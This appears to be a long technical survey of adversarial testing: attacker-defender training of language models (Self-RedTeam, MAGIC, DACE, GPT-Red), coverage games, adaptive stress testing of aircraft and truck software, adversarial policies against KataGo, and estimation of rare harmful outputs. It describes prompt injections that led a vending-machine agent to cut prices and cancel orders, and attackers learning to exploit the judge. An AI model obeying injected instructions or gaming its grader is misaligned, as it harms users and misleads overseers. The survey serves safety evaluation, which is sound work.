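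This works only if both players are close to their best. If the attacker in the second version of the three-prompt game sent prompt 3 once in a million attacks, the defender would be within a millionth of its best possible average even though it failed every time on prompt 3. The attacker would still be almost a full point from its own best.

To confirm that the attacker is within g of its best, a tester has to know the lowest average score on any prompt. Finding that score requires searching all prompts for failures, which is the original problem, and checking every prompt is feasible only when prompts are very short. The training record shows only the worst prompt the attacker has found so far.

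Liu and colleagues say that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. They add rewards for following a set format and for preserving the intent of the original request. They interpret these rewards as restrictions on each player's strategies, so the guarantee covers only attackers that respect the restrictions.

Extra rewards can also change a game's equilibria. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that one class of added rewards, called potential-based, leaves them unchanged, and gives an example outside that class where they change. In the example, the defender is initially indifferent between two responses, so any strategy is an equilibrium. Once a reward for answering is added, the only equilibrium is for the defender to always answer. A theorem about the original game may therefore not apply to the game that developers train on.

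A judge assigns all these scores, so even an exact equilibrium guarantees only that the judge would rate every reply safe. Attackers can learn to exploit the judge instead of the defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which the defender must not output certain symbols, the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counts the Chinese characters as a violation. The paper reports that its attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities.

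### Forcing a system through its states

Game theory can give a tester an exact guarantee when a system's states can all be listed. *Coverage Games for Testing Nondeterministic Systems* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) represents a program as a graph, with a node for each state and arrows for the possible moves between states. The tester chooses the next move in some states and the program chooses it in others. The tester tries to visit as many different states as possible, and the program is assumed to make the moves that most limit that number. The *maximal coverage guarantee* is the number of states that the tester can be sure of visiting.

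One of their examples has four states. From the start, the tester moves to state A or state B. Both lead to a junction, where the program chooses whether to go to A or B next. The program keeps returning to whichever one the tester chose, so the tester can be sure of visiting only three of the four states, or 75%.

A tester that can restart the program can choose A the first time and B the second, and visit all four states. Restarting doesn't help with a state that the program can always avoid, such as the one a server reaches only if it accepts a request. Visiting a state also doesn't prove that the program never fails there, since a program that fails once in 1,000 visits will usually pass.

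#### Why the calculation needs a list of states

Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether the guarantee is at or below a given number is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works. *The Complexity of Coverage* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Majumdar, 2008) studies a version in which the tester groups states into goals and tries to reach as many goals as possible. This version is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still. With a reset that always works, it is co-NP-complete, or easy if the program always responds in the same way.

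The problem can be harder in other ways when the tester has several agents. *Coverage Games* (Kupferman and Shenwald, 2026) studies agents that share a set of goals while a single opponent tries to keep at least one goal from being met. Deciding whether the agents can always succeed is PSPACE-complete. In some of these games neither side has a strategy that always wins, so even if the agents can't guarantee success, the opponent may not be able to guarantee their failure.

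The algorithm that Chatterjee and colleagues describe takes time proportional to the size of the graph and exponential in the number of goals. The graph has to contain every state and every move the program could make. If the graph leaves out even one move, the guarantee could be wrong, because the program might use that move to avoid a state. For a chatbot, each distinct conversation so far is a separate state, so the graph would be far too large to write down.

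The number of states grows quickly even in small programs. Wang and colleagues tested an inventory system with one server and several clients. It has 20 states with two clients, 80 with three and 308 with four. At that rate, 20 clients would give roughly a trillion states.

#### Planned tests against random walks

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of testing such programs when the program's moves are random rather than adversarial. Each visit to a state used one unit of a fixed budget, and each restart used ten. On the inventory system, their best method kept rerunning planned tests that could still reach unvisited states. With four clients and a budget of 3,000, it covered 99.6% of the states on average, compared with 27% for a random walk.

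The random walk did better than the planned tests in one case, a chat system with six clients and 385 states. With a budget of 20,000, it covered 61%, and the planned tests covered 50%. The program had many possible moves in many of its states, so it often departed from the plan and forced restarts that used up budget. A random walk could continue from whatever state the program reached.

### What co-training has achieved

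For language models, nobody can list the states or confirm an equilibrium, so the evidence for these games is how well the trained defenders do against other attacks. Liu and colleagues trained five models with Self-RedTeam and compared them with models trained in only one role.

Training against a changing defender made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% with Self-RedTeam. The effective number of tactics, which accounts for how evenly they were used, was 4.6 with Self-RedTeam and 1.9 with the fixed defender. The attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a separate measure based on the prompts' meaning. But 4.6 is still a small share of the 35 tactics on the list, all of which people already knew.

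The defenders improved too. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 37% on one set of harmful prompts written to get around safety training. The rate was 51% for a model trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. On plainly worded harmful requests from another test set, the success rate fell from 2.2% to zero.

Some of the remaining failures result from keeping the model useful. These figures come from a version that also trained on examples of ordinary helpful answers. Without those examples, Self-RedTeam cut the 74% to 27%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions fell from 37% to 21%.

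During training, the defender's replies to its own attacker were harmless almost 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training was approaching the safe region that the theorem describes. The 37% on outside prompts is a reason to doubt this because, as in the three-prompt game, a defender can respond safely to one attacker almost every time and still fail on many prompts that this attacker doesn't send.

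#### When the attacker gets worse

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this problem in MAGIC, which trains separate models as attacker and defender. They tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against. Its attacks succeeded 33% of the time before training and 44% halfway through, but only 14% by the end.

A defender looks more robust than it is when it is tested against an attacker that has weakened during training. At the end of training, MAGIC's attacker succeeded in 3.8% of its attempts against MAGIC's defender. The attacker that Yu and colleagues trained with their method, DACE, succeeded in 16.3% of its attempts against the same defender.

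To keep attacks varied, DACE divides them into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and gives the attacker extra reward for using neglected cells. Near the end of training, MAGIC's attacker used 46% of the cells and DACE's used 88%. But the attacks were still unevenly spread. The entropy that Yu and colleagues report is equivalent to using 29 cells equally often for MAGIC and 32 for DACE.

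DACE also keeps successful attacks and replays them later, because a defender that learns to resist new attacks can forget how to resist old ones. This addresses the discovery-floor theorem's condition that repaired failures must stay repaired. For each stored attack with s successes and f failures, DACE estimates the chance that it still works as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

A new attack has one success and starts with an estimated success rate of 2/3. One refusal lowers the estimate to 1/2, and a second lowers it to 2/5, at which point DACE deletes the attack. (DACE also gradually discounts old results, but this barely changes these figures.) An attack that works three times in ten has a 49% chance of being refused twice in a row, so the memory favors attacks that work often.

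Defenders trained this way are safer, but determined attackers still get through. Yu and colleagues report these attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Only the first column uses unaltered harmful requests. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of ten strategies works.

| Training | Plain request | Repeated rewriting | Tree search | Several turns of conversation |
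|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26% | 44% | 64% | 95% |
| Self-RedTeam | 19% | 32% | 40% | 90% |
| MAGIC | 13% | 25% | 36% | 85% |
| DACE | 12% | 18% | 33% | 79% |

DACE's grid describes only single messages, so its attacker could not try attacks spread over several turns. Yu and colleagues treat the fall in attack success from 95% to 79% as evidence that the defender learned something more general. That seems fair, but attackers still succeeded on about four out of five harmful requests. The DACE attacker's success rate never exceeded 3.4% against the defender from the same round.

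Loss of variety seems to be a common problem. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, also found that its attackers' methods tended to become less diverse during training. Like MAGIC and DACE, it used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same input and reinforces the better ones. If one kind of attack works best, an attacker trained this way can soon produce little else.

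#### Stopping when nothing changes

A game can also improve a system's defenses without retraining any model. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent attacks a system and another repairs it, and only the system changes between rounds. On a pharmacy program with ten selected vulnerabilities, the defense success rate reached 90% after five rounds. On a filter meant to block harmful prompts, the rate reached 45%.

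RvB's repairs kept the pharmacy program working. In a comparison method where the agents cooperated, attacks on up to 60% of the vulnerabilities failed only because a repair had broken the service. RvB had no such cases. Testing only whether the attack still worked would have counted those broken services as successful repairs.

The pharmacy game stops after five rounds, or earlier if the number of vulnerabilities stays the same for three rounds. This is a practical way to limit the length of the game, but three rounds without change show only that this attacker and this defender have stopped making progress, as happened in the three-prompt game.

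### GPT-Red

The largest published experiment of this kind is OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues released in July 2026. It mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to do something its user didn't ask for, such as sending private data to a stranger. OpenAI started from its model GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as it had for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

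#### Learning from each attempt

GPT-Red can try an attack on the defender, see the result and revise the attack before submitting a final version. Wallace and colleagues measured how much this helps, using an attacker model that they did not train further. They compared independent attempts with an equal number of sequential queries to the defender, in which the attacker used each response to improve the next attack.

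The sequential attacker succeeded on a larger share of the tasks with the same number of queries, and its advantage was clearest when it had many queries. This is direct evidence that adversarial search finds failures faster. A defender's record against independent attempts can therefore overstate how well it will resist an attacker that learns. As with any adaptive search, though, a series of failed attempts would not support the 3/n limit.

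#### One defender or many

In early experiments, GPT-Red's developers trained an attacker against a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained against many defenders at once, including models resistant to different kinds of attack. No single method beats all of these defenders, so the attacker has to probe each one for its own weaknesses.

To check this, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tested the attacks it found against each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which shows that the attacker had learned different methods for different defenders. This is better evidence of variety than differences in wording, because two differently worded prompts can exploit the same weakness. It still doesn't show that the attacker found every weakness in any one defender.

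The attackers also kept improving during self-play. In a smaller controlled run, later versions were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, whereas MAGIC's attacker ended up worse than it began. The two projects differ in several ways, including the amount of computation and the attacker's ability to query the defender, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the contrasting results.

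#### Results and remaining failures

GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human testers had in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. After practicing in a simulation, it also successfully attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

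OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked the model in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded. On one especially difficult class of attack, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for the earlier GPT-5.1. But GPT-Red supplied attacks for both training and testing, so these results could overstate how well GPT-5.6 resists a different attacker.

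The human-written attacks from the competition are a more independent check, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues also kept some attacks, tasks and entire areas of use out of GPT-5.6's training, then tested the model on them. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some of the apparent failures were scoring errors, and real products have further safeguards that the competition-style test left out. But failure rates of 11% to just under 50% are far above one in a million, and an attacker who fails can usually try again.

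GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns, and attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot, so the defender that trains against it gets less practice with them too.

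## Experiments in driving, robot and game simulators

Nobody knows how often a large chatbot fails, so it is hard to tell how much an attacker like GPT-Red has missed. Missed failures are easier to measure in driving and robot simulators. If each run takes little compute, researchers can run a system millions of times on ordinary inputs and treat the share of runs that fail as the true failure probability p. They can then limit random simulation and adversarial search to far fewer runs and score both against p. This estimate of p has a margin of error, though, and includes only failures that the simulator can produce.

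### Learning from weaker versions of the system

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made this comparison in 2018 on two tasks. In the first, an agent drives a car around simulated tracks. Each input is a track shape, and a failure is any collision with a wall. The second task uses the simulated humanoid that falls about once in 110,000 attempts, and each input is the standing pose in which it starts.

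The search uses the neural network described earlier, which predicts each input's chance of failure. The network learned from the results of weaker versions of the agent, already recorded during the agent's training, so collecting its data required no extra runs.

To find a failure, the search draws a batch of ordinary inputs, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this with a new batch until the agent fails. If the predictor were perfect, running the single most dangerous input repeatedly would be quickest. Drawing new batches guards against the predictor being wrong about which input is most dangerous.

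The table shows how many runs each method needed. The first two rows give the median over five agents. The last two give the number of runs needed to estimate p to within a factor of three with 95% reliability.

| Goal | Random simulation | With the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crash, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| First fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Crash rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
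| Fall rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The search reduces time less than it reduces the number of runs, because the predictor takes time to train. Random simulation took 77 hours on average to find a fall. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training, so it was about 61 times faster. In driving, it was 27 times faster.

The saving over random simulation is smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding one failure, because a search can concentrate on the worst inputs, while an estimate has to sample every region where the agent fails. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three is also a lenient target. The humanoid falls only about five times in 510,000 random runs.

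The estimates also helped in choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In random simulation, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank them. The version selected using the predictor's estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random simulation.

#### How much the coverage claim shows

Uesato and colleagues conclude that their method has good coverage, meaning that it samples all possible failures. They argue that if it had badly undersampled some failures, those failures would have had huge weights and made the estimates unreliable.

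This argument depends on knowing the true p. A test that misses a failing region can still look precise, and only an independent count exposes the mistake. Uesato and colleagues had such a count, from 5 million ordinary runs in driving and 20 million with the humanoid. The humanoid count took over 1,300 times as many runs as the estimate it checked. Testers need the method only when they can't do that many runs, and then they have no comparable way to confirm its coverage.

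Even this check can overlook missed failures. A method that never found half of the falls would settle on an estimate of p/2, which is within a factor of three of p. Uesato and colleagues report similar results with other tolerances, but the humanoid's reference figure was itself uncertain by up to 20%, so a method could miss a failure mode responsible for a tenth of all falls without the comparison revealing it. If a failure mode occurs once in 20 million runs, there is a 37% chance that the reference runs don't include it.

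Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure on some inputs, a short test will often underestimate p. They expect this risk to be smaller because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the danger, and because the humanoid's predictor predicts higher chances of failure for poses unlike those in its training data.

#### Whether weaker agents fail in the same way

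Suppose an agent's chance of failing on input x is g(x) · h, where g depends on how hard the input is and h on how weak the agent is. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its records provide information about g 100 times as fast. An error in the predictor's estimate of h is harmless because it multiplies every prediction by the same number, which doesn't change which input ranks highest and cancels out of the importance weights.

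Real agents follow this formula only roughly, and the braking car might not follow it at all. If early versions hit pedestrians in all kinds of clothing, mostly at high speed, the predictor would learn to favor high speeds and might never pick out reflective strips.

Another, simpler search replayed the inputs on which the agent had failed during training, starting with the most recent. This worked well for most of the humanoids, with a median of about 10,000 runs to find a fall. But one of the five no longer fell on any of the old inputs, although it still fell on others, so the search had to switch to random simulation and needed about 220,000 runs.

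In driving, replaying past failures did no better than random simulation. Fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur under the operating distribution, and by then the agent handled all of them. An agent can learn to pass the cases it once failed while the underlying fault remains, so a faulty system can pass a test set of old failures.

### Looking for the most likely failure

Some failures are too far-fetched to be useful. An oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the crash. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

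maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where the s are the simulator's successive states, the a are disturbances such as sensor errors, and E is the set of failure states.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a learning program that chooses a disturbance at each step of a simulation. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance, and the program's reward is the logarithm of this probability. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a penalty, which is larger the further the run was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the penalty is large enough, the most probable path to failure earns the highest total reward. For example, a failure caused by three disturbances with a chance of 1 in 50 each, or 1 in 125,000 together, scores higher than a failure caused by a single disturbance with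 a chance of 1 in 1,000,000.

#### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three.

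In one typical case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. The aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one, so it climbed towards the other. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received the same instruction and flew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The 18% is the share of encounters that the search could steer into a failure, not a failure rate. In a random simulation of about 6 million encounters, a later prototype failed 1.7 times in 10,000. The search found no failure in the other 82 encounters, but this doesn't show that the system is safe. As Lee and colleagues point out, a failure may have been impossible in those encounters, or the search may have missed one.

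Another search targeted encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS, the older system, does not. Of 27,000 paths, 28 ended that way. When the roles were reversed, 39 did. ACAS X was also safer in random simulations, where its failure rate was 17 to 54% lower, so the search ranked the two systems correctly. But the ratio of 39 to 28 doesn't measure their relative risk, because both counts depend on which paths the search explored.

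*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) compared AST with random simulation and the cross-entropy method on software that predicts an aircraft's path. AST found more failures than the other two methods, and its failures were more severe and more likely to occur.

#### A commercial self-driving truck

Most experiments in simulators test simple driving software that fails often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the main scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. A standard model of driver behavior crashed in 40% of random runs, while the commercial software didn't crash in any of 2,000 runs.

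After 1,000 training runs, AST caused a collision in 95% of 300 further runs. It had also caused collisions in 877 of the training runs, so the first collision came by run 124 at the latest. But Warner and colleagues had already used 4,500 runs to try 15 combinations of settings, with 300 runs each. At two of the learning rates, AST caused collisions in only 3% of runs. Counting these earlier runs, AST used more runs than random simulation did. The experiment can't show how many times faster AST was, because nobody knows how many random runs it would have taken to find a collision. The 2,000 random runs without a collision only put an upper limit of about 1 in 670 on p.

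AST's collisions also depended on very unlikely errors. Warner and colleagues compared AST with DiFS, a method that trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of runs, uses it to generate new runs, and repeats. The logarithm of a failure's probability density averaged −2,870 for AST and −1,490 for DiFS. If these are natural logarithms, a typical AST failure was about 10^599 times less likely. Lowering the penalty for ending without a collision made AST's failures more plausible, but AST then found fewer of them.

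DiFS caused only nine collisions in its 300 final runs, but they were more varied than AST's, and the errors behind them were about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can, which leaves five failures of the planning software. AST's collisions cost about 2 cents each in computing and DiFS's cost 52 cents, so a tester who compared only the cost per collision would choose AST, even though its failures were far less likely to happen in use.

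Search also found more safety violations than random testing in CARLA, another driving simulator, according to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025). The search method, PAFOT, tries small variations on high-risk scenarios.

### Training the surrounding traffic

AST and DiFS produced no estimate of how often the truck would crash in use. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, March 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling to estimate crash rates. In their simulations, the surrounding cars usually behave as cars do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network gives one of them a higher chance of making a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The method then weights each crash according to how likely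 the same moves are in ordinary traffic.

Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't raise the crash rate in a simpler version of this task, where the goal was to cause as many crashes as possible, because almost all of its training data came from moments when no crash was close. Feng and colleagues removed those moments, which made up 99.3% of all time steps, from the training data. The network then learned to cause crashes, including one in which three cars boxed in the car under test.

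For estimating the crash rate, they needed a different reward. Each crash earns minus the product of two weights, P(x)/Q(x) and P(x)/B(x), where P is ordinary traffic, Q is the traffic distribution that the network is learning, and B is the distribution that supplies the training runs. Averaged over runs drawn from B, this comes to

−Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x),

which is minus the sum in the variance formula for importance sampling. Maximizing the reward therefore minimizes the variance. B has to stay fixed during training for this to work. When Feng and colleagues instead took training runs from the latest version of Q, crashes became more common as training went on, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

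The next table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
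| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

In the first test, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but reduced the testing effort by only a tenth of that factor, because the crashes had very unequal weights. The counts exclude the runs used to train the traffic. That training might serve several systems, since the same traffic, without retraining, also tested a second driving system about 1,000 times faster than ordinary traffic did.

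Feng and colleagues checked the first test against 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. The overall crash rate, the mix of crash types and the speeds at impact all agreed. But at 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, those runs contain only about 37 crashes. That is enough to confirm the overall rate to within about 27%, but too few to check rare types of crash closely. A type that accounts for a fortieth of all crashes would appear about once.

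The largest reductions in testing are the least well verified. They come from test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual cars that its software perceived as real. Nobody could drive the car 25 million times, so that figure must be a calculation, and there is no independent count to compare it with. The tests also varied only the traffic and the road layout, so they could not reveal a fault that depends on weather.

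### Sampling near the edge of the failing region

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* tests its upper limit for weighted runs in two simulators. The method first searches for the boundary between passing and failing inputs. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, usually picks the next input where the model's prediction is least certain, and occasionally picks one at random. It then encloses the inputs predicted to fail in a single convex shape, and mixes samples from this shape with ordinary samples.

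In the cruise-control test, a car must brake to avoid hitting the one in front. The starting conditions would all be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car can brake at only 3. It therefore fails on a thin strip of starting conditions at the edge of that set. It failed in 0.845% of 100 million random runs.

With 100 times as many runs, the gap between the weighted limit and this value shrank about 100-fold, while the gap for the usual limit from random runs shrank about 10-fold. The share of ordinary draws in the mixture made almost no difference.

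The search did only slightly better than random sampling in the second test. A quadrotor drone, whose state has 12 variables, had to stay between 0.92 and 1.5 metres high after its first second of flight. Each method used a million runs, with a confidence level of 99.9999%. The weighted limit on p was 1.38%, the random limit was 1.43%, and the true value was about 1.37%. The weighted method took only 15% of its draws from the shape because the shape missed some of the failures.

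Failures in both tests were common enough for random simulation to do well. The quadrotor would fail about 13,700 times in a million random runs. If no run had failed, the weighted limit would have been the looser of the two, as explained earlier.

### A weakness that self-play missed in Go

Programs that play the board game Go train by playing against themselves, so their training is already a kind of adversarial test. In idealized versions of self-play, the players converge to a Nash equilibrium. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested how close KataGo had come to this equilibrium. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time and had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

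Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its reply to any position, but could not see the network's parameters. With 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training used, it learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

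A new adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is well beyond human strength. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. Its training used 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

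The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy by studying its games and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

A likely explanation is that both sides in self-play misjudge the ring in the same way, so neither learns to exploit the error. Training leaves the failure in place, as in the game with three prompts. Random simulation with self-play games would correctly show that such losses are rare, but that rate is a poor guide to results against an opponent who plays for the ring every time.

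#### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the trap. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

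Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defense after more training and also tested two others. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, getting the December 2023 version to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but fewer when KataGo searched further.

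The second defense had nine rounds. In each, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. The final defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary that had never played against the intermediate defenders. With less than 5% of the defender's computation, it won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. It won 4% at 4,096 positions, so the training had made attacks harder.

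The third defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was the cause. The new program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78% of games to an adversary that used the ring.

Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round game, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring that differed in size, location or the stones inside. Human players can easily learn to avoid all of these variations, but a defender that had learned to handle some of them could still lose to another. Under the discovery-floor theorem, each variation that survives a repair is a separate failure that the tester has to find and repair.

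## Experiments on language models

Language models have a source of randomness that many simulators lack. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

A failure can be rare because few people send the prompt that causes it (a small P(x) in the formula p = Σ P(x) · f(x)), or because the model seldom gives the bad response to a common prompt (a small f(x)).

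Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in a million and never fails on the others, while model B fails once in a million runs on every prompt. Both have a p of one in a million, and a random test that sends each prompt once can't distinguish them. An attacker who repeats one request a million times has a 63% chance of getting a failure from model B. The same attack will almost certainly produce no failures from model A, but anyone who learns the bad prompt can make model A fail every time.

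Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, sort earlier experiments by this distinction.

### Rare prompts in small models

Wu and Hilton studied rare prompts in three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They always took the model's most probable next token, so each prompt either caused a given output or didn't. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and random sequences of Spanish tokens. They counted the next token as a failure if it was one particular target.

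To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They then picked targets, usually 256 per distribution, with estimated probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could make about 2^16 (65,536) model calls. Even the most common target would appear only 0.7 times on average in that many calls, so random simulation usually reports zero. The reference estimates are also imprecise for the rarest targets, because a target with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Its estimate could easily be off by half.

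Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for suitable prompts with gradients, which approximate how the model's score for the target would change if a token changed. One adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. It borrows from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Wu and Hilton also tested the recombination of activations described earlier and a baseline that fits a bell curve to the model's scores.

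The loss for each estimate p̂ of a true probability p is p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to random simulation) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
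| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole prompts | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On average, both importance-sampling methods did better than the other methods, and the random walk did best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Which of the two did better also varied between input distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 on one distribution, where the token-by-token method scored 2.30 (lower is better), but it did worse on the Spanish prompts, with 2.19 against 1.66.

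Even the best methods gave rough estimates. A method whose estimates were always 11 times too high, or always 3.8 times too low, would also score about 1.48. The methods made the same number of calls but needed different amounts of computation, because importance sampling requires gradients and a new search for every target, whereas recombination uses one set of runs for all 256 targets.

The scoring also gave every method some help. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often produced, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not have those true probabilities. They introduce a loss that stays finite at zero, and a new method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations.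 Their method usually beats recombination when the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, but recombination can win when the loss penalizes underestimates much more, because recombination tends to overestimate.

### Rare responses to 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and measured rare responses. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and added no jailbreaks. For each request, they sampled 10,000 answers at random and generated one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. A judge model scored the answers. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

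| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy answers exposed a problem with 5 of the 313 requests, while the random answers exposed one with about 232. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 answers per request, and less safe after that.

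A fallible judge could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer on 63% of requests even for a model that never failed. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms are less common than that. Even if all of its 17.9% were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the rate would be about 1 in 50,000 answers. If the judge erred equally often on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, false alarms would produce only about 18%, far below that model's 74%.

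### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

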